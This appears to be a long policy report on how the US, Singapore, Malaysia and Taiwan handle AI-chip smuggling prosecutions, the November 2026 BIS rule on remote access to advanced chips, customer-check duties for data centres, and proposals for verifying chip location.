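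The talks had begun when Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November and discussed the case with Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. On 16 November she said that both sides would keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

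In return, Singapore also wants some kind of exception for legitimate businesses to the November rule, which requires US licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed by 18 November to follow up on arrangements for trusted access.

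Neither government has published terms for the enforcement mechanism, so any account of it is partly guesswork. Wong's wording suggests that American officials would do more of the checking themselves, with Singapore's consent. That could mean more post-shipment verifications, or access to Singapore's trade records on agreed conditions. Singapore could then help without prosecuting anyone for breaking American rules or changing its policy on unilateral controls.

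This would mostly help the Americans, who had already obtained a visit and an interview in June 2025 just by asking. Singapore had trouble getting records from the United States, a problem that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong raised again on 27 November. "We can't do investigations in other countries," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026), so Singapore needed others to supply evidence. He added that the government was reviewing its own regulations and monitoring.

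To address Singapore's complaint, a mechanism would need a named American contact and a deadline for replies, or at least a duty to say when a request has been refused and why. If Singapore's police had been told in 2025 that their request was refused because American prosecutors had their own case, they could have decided sooner whether to wait for that case and whether to keep Alice Huang's passport in the meantime.

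Another difficulty is that American officials with better access in Singapore would find invoices there but few machines, because the servers in Singapore's case passed through on their way to Malaysia and never entered the local market. Malaysia has offered to collaborate with both governments but has announced no comparable arrangement. Unless it joins, officials in Singapore could confirm what a buyer had declared but would have to ask Malaysia whether the declaration was true.

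## Prosecuting server smuggling under several countries' laws

Singapore's police could not prove a case against Alice Huang, but prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged other people over the same kind of trade. The alleged schemes follow a similar pattern, in which a company tells a server maker that it will use the servers itself, takes delivery in South-East Asia and then sends them on to China. American prosecutors charge this as exporting without a licence, Singaporean prosecutors charge it as defrauding the server maker, and Malaysian customs officers investigate it as moving chips without a permit.

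| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiring to break export controls; smuggling | Fraud by false representation; money laundering | Exporting or transhipping AI chips without a permit |
| What prosecutors must prove | The accused knew the servers were going to China without a licence, and that this was illegal | The accused knowingly lied to a supplier | The chips had no permit, and perhaps that the shipper suspected a forbidden use |
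| Maximum prison term | 20 years for the main count | 20 years for each fraud charge | Depends on the charge, and customs has announced none |
| Main evidence | Orders, emails, bank records, video | Statements to suppliers, money in bank accounts | The servers and their customs declarations |
| Status | One guilty plea; the other defendants are presumed innocent | Five people and six companies charged | No arrests reported by 28 October 2026 |

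### Charging the export in the United States

The largest case is against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder arrested in March 2026. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They filed the indictment on 17 March and unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

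The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers from Supermicro, supposedly for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department quantified the diversion for only one period, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

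Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers were in China and the conspirators had set out thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors. The conspirators later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

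To prove the main charge, prosecutors must show that the defendants agreed to send the servers to China without a licence and knew that this was unlawful. The replicas are strong evidence of that knowledge, since people with a lawful order have no reason to build fake servers. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

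Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea was part of an agreement with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was free on a $5 million bond, with a trial date of 2 November 2026. No verdict is publicly known. Despite Sun's plea, prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

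The second large case is against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. FBI agents and their partners arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He allegedly bought more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024 by telling American manufacturers that the users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries did not then need a licence, so the false destination was enough to get the servers out of the United States.

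The evidence against Lui includes a January 2024 email in which he told a co-conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). An export-compliance form sent with the email indicated that the Malaysian company understood the ban on sending the servers to restricted destinations. Such a form makes it harder for those involved to claim ignorance. Lui then ordered 27 of the servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million.

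A packing list showed that the 27 servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reported that, soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that they had all gone to China. Accounts of the indictment do not explain why the official received the email or what he or she did with it. Malaysia's permit rule was still more than a year away, so the official may have had no obvious offence to pursue. Bank records show that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

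Lui faces up to 20 years for conspiring to break export controls, 20 for conspiring to launder money and 10 for smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. The smuggling maximum is twice what the Supermicro defendants face for conspiring to smuggle, because prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling itself. He is presumed innocent, and no plea is publicly known.

The smaller American cases also often involve transit through South-East Asia. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over chips that their California company allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Three other people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

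American investigators could obtain most of this evidence at home, since the manufacturers, many of the emails and some of the bank accounts were in the United States. The warehouse video is the clearest exception. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors thanked the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which handles evidence requests to other countries, so a foreign government may have supplied some of the material, though prosecutors did not name one.

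### Charging the lie in Singapore

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip that servers sent to Malaysia might contain Nvidia chips and might be sent on from there. The tip did not come from any government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. They charged three men the next day, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

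Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim were senior officers of the Aperia group of companies. Lim, the chief financial officer of one Aperia company, was not charged until April 2026. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was only an employee when he controlled the company. These details come from the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

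The prosecution has to prove that these statements were false and that the defendants knew it, but not that the servers reached China or even left Singapore. Some of the allegedly false statements were made to Dell's Singapore branch, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), so the police could presumably compel disclosure of the records locally. In the Megaspeed investigation, however, the police needed records probably held in the United States and Malaysia.

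In July 2026 the police added money laundering charges and charged four companies, which face fines. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house. The police have barred its sale and seized a further S$1 million from bank accounts. Fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and money laundering up to 10.

On 13 November the police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies he helped to run had bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. They allege that he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Treating the servers as criminal proceeds allowed prosecutors to charge the next buyer even though he had not made the original false statements. If these were the servers that Aperia had promised to keep, the 41 sales would be good evidence that the promise was false.

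The case now involves five people and six companies. None of the first four defendants had entered a plea by July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*.

### Taiwan's cases

Investigators in Taiwan searched the homes of six people and, according to press reports, some Supermicro offices. Supermicro denied there was a raid and said it had voluntarily given the police access to employees' computers. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwanese prosecutors soon afterwards indicted nine people over smuggled servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer model than the chips in the Earthmade case.

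Taiwan also matters to the American prosecution because Supermicro's servers passed through its facilities there and Chang is a Taiwanese citizen. The United States and Taiwan have had a legal assistance agreement since 2002 but no extradition treaty. If Chang is in Taiwan, American prosecutors could ask for evidence about him much more easily than bring him to New York, so a Taiwanese charge might be the only way to try him.

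### Malaysia's permit rule and seizures

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The government used Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods, and did not add the chips to its list of strategic goods. Section 12 requires shippers who know or have reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted use to notify the authorities 30 days in advance.

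The choice of Section 12 may make prosecutions harder. Its restricted uses relate to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The trade ministry's announcement suggests that every shipment needs a permit, but a defendant could argue that the Act requires one only where the shipper had reason to suspect a link to such weapons. Prosecutors would find that difficult to prove for servers bound for an ordinary data centre. They could avoid the question by charging a false customs declaration.

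Customs officers have made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, both in the free trade zone, where goods can wait for a connecting flight.

| | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Estimated value | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Intended destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |
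| Inquiries in Malaysia | Freight company questioned | Company that handled the shipment questioned |

Malaysian customs linked both shipments in the table to a syndicate behind at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. The two shipments add up to RM102.4 million, so the other three cases probably involved little hardware. Nobody had been arrested by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

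There is no public evidence that foreign intelligence prompted either seizure. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) attributed the June find to an inspection by the airport's own enforcement team, and customs described the October one in similar terms. A tip is still possible, because officials have good reason to keep one secret while they pursue a syndicate. American influence on the rule itself is better documented, as Malaysia introduced the permits under pressure from the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

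### How many chips are diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers had to rely on press reports and other partial evidence. The Information later reported a figure of 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, for one alleged network, according to Outlook India. That figure probably includes chips in servers that never left South-East Asia.

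The court cases allow a rougher estimate from below. Lui's 27 servers cost about $282,000 each, or about $35,000 per chip, since a standard server of that type holds eight chips. The table divides the sums in the other cases by that price to estimate the number of chips. Some of Supermicro's servers held newer, more expensive chips, so the true numbers for that case are probably lower.

| Basis | Value | Approximate chips | What the figure covers |
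|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian seizures, June and October 2026 | $25 million | 800, counted at eight per server | Chips that officials actually hold |
| Earthmade indictment | Over $300 million | 8,500 | Alleged smuggling, 2023–24 |
| Supermicro indictment, spring 2025 | At least $510 million | 14,500 | Alleged diversion in a few weeks |
| Supermicro indictment, all orders | $2.5 billion | 71,000 | Everything the buyer ordered, an upper limit |
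| The Information | At least $7.5 billion | 240,000 | One alleged network |

If the allegations are true, the two American cases together involved between 23,000 and 80,000 chips. The Malaysian seizures amount to 1 to 4 percent of that total and about a third of 1 percent of The Information's figure. The comparison is loose because the seizures date from 2026 and the other figures cover earlier years. Even so, the seizures would have to grow many times over to take more than a small part of smugglers' stock.

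The United States has few officials abroad to look for smuggled servers. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed overseas, though that number may have grown since, and one officer covered both South-East Asia and Australia. The agency completed roughly 1,500 checks abroad in the 2023 fiscal year, but these covered every kind of controlled goods.

More visits would help only if the inspectors looked beyond the labels. In the Supermicro case, an officer who compared serial numbers with a list could have approved the replicas. Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed them within minutes, but it makes each visit longer, which is hard for one officer responsible for a dozen countries.

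### What local charges can and cannot reach

A local fraud charge is a good substitute for an export charge when the lie, the person who told it and the money are all in the same country. The Aperia defendants face the same maximum sentence per fraud charge as Liaw faces on his main count, and Singapore has frozen what it alleges is Wei's profit. Singapore did this without enforcing an American rule or needing another country's permission, and the investigation started from a local tip.

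The charge works less well when people inside the supplier are involved. Singapore's prosecutors present Supermicro as a victim of the Aperia defendants' lies. American prosecutors allege that in the same period one of Supermicro's founders, Liaw, was helping a different customer lie to Supermicro's compliance staff. Nobody has publicly linked Liaw to the Singapore defendants, but a defence lawyer could ask whether anyone at Supermicro believed what Aperia told them, and the answer would be in the company's internal records. Supermicro says it was responsive to the Singapore authorities, although the Ministry of Home Affairs complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

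Malaysia's approach has the opposite weakness, since customs can seize the servers without identifying the people behind the shipment. The only people customs is known to have questioned work for the freight companies involved. The sender and buyer were in different foreign countries, and a freight company may know little about either party.

None of these prosecutions has reached the buyers in China. Reports named Alibaba as the recipient of the Supermicro servers, but the company denied it. Prosecutors say executives of the South-East Asian company that placed the orders took part, but none of them is among the three defendants. American prosecutors can charge such people while they are abroad, but would have to wait for them to travel to have them arrested. China does not enforce American export controls, so a request to Beijing for help would fail the test of dual unlawfulness unless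 the servers also entered China in breach of its own customs law.

The 102 servers in Malaysian custody could help identify some of these missing people. Each should have a serial number, unless the smugglers removed it, and the manufacturer should know who first bought the machine and what that buyer declared. With a list of those numbers, investigators in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States could check whether any servers are connected to their cases. Malaysian customs has declined to say where the October shipment came from, and no government has announced such a check.

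## The US rule of November 2026 on chips and remote computing

In the smuggling cases, prosecutors allege that servers left South-East Asia for China. Chinese companies could also use American chips without moving them, by renting time on servers in Malaysia or Singapore over the internet. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such renting anywhere in the world and requires US licences for advanced chips going to five countries. BIS did not need those countries' consent, because the rule works through the companies that sell, own and run the chips.

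### How renting escaped the earlier controls

US export controls apply to goods, and a customer who rents computing power receives no goods. BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity was not an export to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It did not specify whether this covered chips that stayed in a third country while a Chinese company used them remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

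The US government had already tried other measures. In October 2024 BIS began a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators had to accept a thorough review, which could include details of their customers, and that the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into licensing tiers and controlled the export of some trained models as well as chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally repeals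 both the AI Diffusion Rule and the advance approval scheme.

Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Industry groups and foreign governments opposed the bill, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted, and it has not become law.

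BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The November rule instead regulates the renting of computing power through controls on the chips themselves. If a data centre starts using its chips for a forbidden customer, BIS treats the change as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even though they haven't moved. WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows all of this. The question may never reach a court, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review.

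BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, but will accept them until 19 January 2027. According to the agency's announcement (BIS 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. An agency rarely says that others wrote its rule, and WilmerHale saw the statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Three licence requirements

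| Destination of the chips | When a licence is necessary | Main exemption | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre in any foreign country | The centre gives companies from listed countries more than 12 million TPP | Computing used only to recommend products or content | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | For any use | Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent | Case by case |
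| United Arab Emirates | For any use | Deals that involve only pre-approved entities | Presumption of approval |

The listed countries are Macau and 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The first requirement depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, and a data centre operator in Norway has to ask the same questions about its customers as one in Malaysia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) incorrectly described the requirement as a control on data centres in embargoed countries.

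According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The exemption for recommendation systems would cover software that ranks videos on a social media feed, but not anything that generates text, images or code.

The second requirement covers advanced chips, and servers containing them, whatever their purpose. A supplier would need a licence to send a single H100 server to a Malaysian university, but could send thousands of them to Google's own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided it reported the shipments to BIS every month. Each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the destination (National Law Review, 2026). This exemption probably covers much of the Malaysian market, since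 the largest operators there are mostly Western. It does not extend to the first requirement, so Google would need a licence to rent a large block of those chips to a Chinese company.

The United Arab Emirates got better terms through a separate US rule in July 2026, which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) cites as "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Importers there can expect approval, while those in Singapore cannot. This gives the five governments a reason to seek their own deals, and Singapore's request for "trusted access" is probably an attempt to get one.

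### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit for H100s is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000, or 750 chips, and the requirement applies from the 751st.

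| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 (2022–2024) | 16,000 | 750 |
| Blackwell, in a 72-chip rack (2024) | 40,000 | 300 |

These figures are rounded. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, advises companies to use official technical data rather than advertised speeds.

Ninety-four standard servers hold just over 750 H100s and would cost about $26 million at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid for his servers. Four Blackwell racks stay below the limit, and a fifth exceeds it. By comparison, a single Megaspeed contract with an Alibaba subsidiary covered 440 Blackwell systems. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export, without a licence, more than twice as much computing power as a low-volume order.

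DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. At the limit of 750 chips, the same training would take about five months. A Chinese company could still train a model of that size without a licence, but the strongest models of 2026 probably need many times more computing power.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked data centres. If it rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site provides 4.8 million TPP, well below the limit, but BIS counts the total of 14.4 million if the sites are linked. Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. In AnJie Broad's reading, common ownership alone does not link them.

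That leaves a way around the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers, which would be lawful. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on all 7,000 chips, because training needs constant, fast communication between them. But it could use the chips to run many smaller experiments or to answer requests from a finished model's users.

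It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has 8 million TPP and together they have 16 million. AnJie Broad thinks the wording leaves open whether BIS counts customers separately, so a cautious operator would add their use together.

### Customer checks by private companies

The main evidence for enforcing the limit is who a data centre's customers are. The operator has this information, often in a country where BIS has no power to demand documents. To work around this, the rule places four duties on companies that deal in the chips.

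1. Before shipping, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must keep records of this.
2. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships.
3. The supplier must tell the buyer that using the chips above the limit for companies from listed countries would need a licence.
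4. If the data centre later starts such a use, its owner or operator must get the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

Suppliers cannot protect themselves by not asking data centres for information. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The presumption gives the data centre a reason to answer, because its next order depends on doing so. The supplier's sales department can ask by sending a form, whereas mutual legal assistance would need a request between governments.

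Some operators cannot fill in the form honestly. Colocation companies rent buildings, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, so they may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Most Malaysian operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The presumption affects operators that do not know who the end users are in the same way as operators that are hiding them.

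The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to sign contracts that prohibit forbidden use and resale and give them the right to audit, suspend or expel customers. It also advises lenders to check borrowers' customers before financing a project. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to the information it now needs.

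The checks will produce many records, but someone still has to verify them. In the Supermicro and Aperia cases, the alleged fraud involved false statements to suppliers that had asked the right question. A front company can lie about its owners as easily as about where a server is going. BIS could catch some lies by comparing suppliers' records, but it has few officials in the region to visit the data centres.

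### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to companies from listed countries before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. AnJie Broad puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied. Operators that miss the deadline face unspecified future export restrictions. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

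The transition is badly defined given its short deadline. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume the 12 million TPP limit applies. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Katten noted that the preamble appears to require a licence after 90 days even for recommendation systems, which the rule exempts.

BIS also claims that much of this renting was already illegal. It now says its 2023 control always covered shipments to a data centre where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half the computing power. It told companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". A company could reply that BIS had told the industry for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

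A data centre operator applying for a licence has to describe its Chinese customers, and the description may be evidence of an earlier violation. The claim could also matter in the Megaspeed case. If an Alibaba subsidiary used most of a data centre that Megaspeed had filled with Nvidia chips, American prosecutors might argue that the original shipment was illegal, without having to show that any servers reached China.

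### Pressure on transit countries

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, countries that tolerate evasion could face measures including restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations for the companies involved. The restrictions on exports to the United States would affect industries unrelated to chips, which matters a great deal to Malaysia and Singapore as exporters.

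The licensing process also puts pressure on governments, but less openly. When a company in one of the five countries applies, BIS will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore have its application weakened because Malaysia's customs service had not answered an American question. Officials can expect to hear about such problems from local businesses as well as from the US embassy.

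The earlier approval scheme also required assurances from host governments, but only from those that wanted to take part, and approved data centres got easier access to chips in return. Under the November rule, the five countries need licences from the start and can only hope that cooperation will make licences easier to get. BIS has not set criteria for leaving the list.

Nothing in the rule obliges the United States to help in return, so it does not settle Singapore's complaint over the Supermicro evidence.

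### Reactions in South-East Asia

On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He wanted to see the manifests for past shipments before accusing any tenant of re-exporting chips. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised compliance and said Malaysia was tightening its own controls, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

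A proposed Malaysian law would also make data centres declare, for the first time, the US-controlled chips they import and their electricity use. The trade ministry has started to gather data on their customers, but in November it still had no details of those based in China. The government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, so the US deadline may pass before Malaysia has the legal power to require this information.

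On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept an American condition on the export of chips that US companies make in the country, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told Trump this at a summit in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks concerned the manufacture of chips, not the licences for importing them, but they suggest that the rule has become part of a wider trade negotiation in which Malaysia wants to keep both American and Chinese investors.

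Singapore responded more cautiously. Ng reported that while the government studied the rule, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all set up operations in Singapore. Their presence supports the argument that much of Singapore's demand is legitimate.

### Nvidia and the investors

On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The report, which CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, relied on three unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm the report the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*. If the report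 is accurate, Nvidia went further than the rule, which allows shipments under licence, though the company may only have been pausing until it knew how to comply.

A cloud company executive described "sheer chaos in the region" to the newspaper and said, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution." The newspaper reported that providers would get the 90-day licence by proving they had no restricted customers, but the law firms read the licence as a requirement for providers that do have such customers. Operators who followed the newspaper's version might apply for a licence they did not need.

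The clearest reported effect on investment involves Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance might abandon the deal. The rule targets this kind of arrangement, so BIS would probably consider this effect a success.

Estimates of the wider damage are modest. The Malaysian bank CIMB calculated that, in the worst case it considered, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The rating agency Fitch expects data-centre investment across Asia-Pacific to slow and become more selective. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first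 nine months of 2026, so even a moderate slowdown would be noticeable.

### What a location check could prove

Customer records show who claims to be using the chips, while a location check would show roughly where the chips are without an inspector's visit. The usual proposal is to estimate location from the time a message takes to travel.

1. A trusted server, in Singapore for example, sends the chip a random number.
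2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply in less than 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could not get around this by forwarding the message through a computer in Malaysia, because that would only add to the delay.

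A slow reply proves much less, because a chip in Malaysia behind a congested network could also take 40 milliseconds. Repeated tests from several servers would reduce this problem. If the owner disconnects a chip from the internet, it will not answer, which is suspicious but also normal for some secure facilities. The method also fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in another machine.

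Such a location check would have helped in several of the smuggling cases. The replica servers in the Supermicro case could not have signed a reply, so auditors would have found them without comparing labels. Singapore's police could have learned whether the servers declared for Malaysia were still near Malaysia, but not what the buyer had intended when signing the declaration. A location check would not detect remote renting, because chips that serve Alibaba from a Malaysian data centre are where their owner said they would be. The November rule addresses renting through its customer checks.

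Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. It would require the Commerce Department to make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips within six months of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not where it was supposed to be. The Remote Access Security Act contains no such requirement. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

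Nvidia has objected to compulsory tracking and to any means of switching chips off remotely. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional location software. The software could reassure suppliers about honest customers, but smugglers would not install it. Proposals to track chips have also caused diplomatic problems. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, citing American calls for tracking features, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden security weaknesses. Other governments might also hesitate to run public services on chips that report their location to an American company.

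### Compared with cooperation by consent

| | The November rule | Cooperation by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In force within days of its release | Sixteen months after Singapore first asked about Supermicro, it had received little |
| Coverage | Any foreign data centre with controlled chips | Countries that agree, in the cases they accept |
| What it produces | Refused sales and customer records in company files | Searches, interviews and records that a court can use |
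| Who pays | Suppliers, data centres and their customers | Police and regulators |
| Cost to goodwill | High, because BIS imposes it without agreement | Low, unless one side stops answering |

The argument for the rule is that it was faster and covered more countries than separate agreements would have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access the "path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around chip controls, and no transit country had a law against it. Agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore would have taken years, and Chinese companies could have moved to a fifth country in the meantime. Within a month of the rule's release, Malaysia had started collecting customer data that years of informal contact had not produced.

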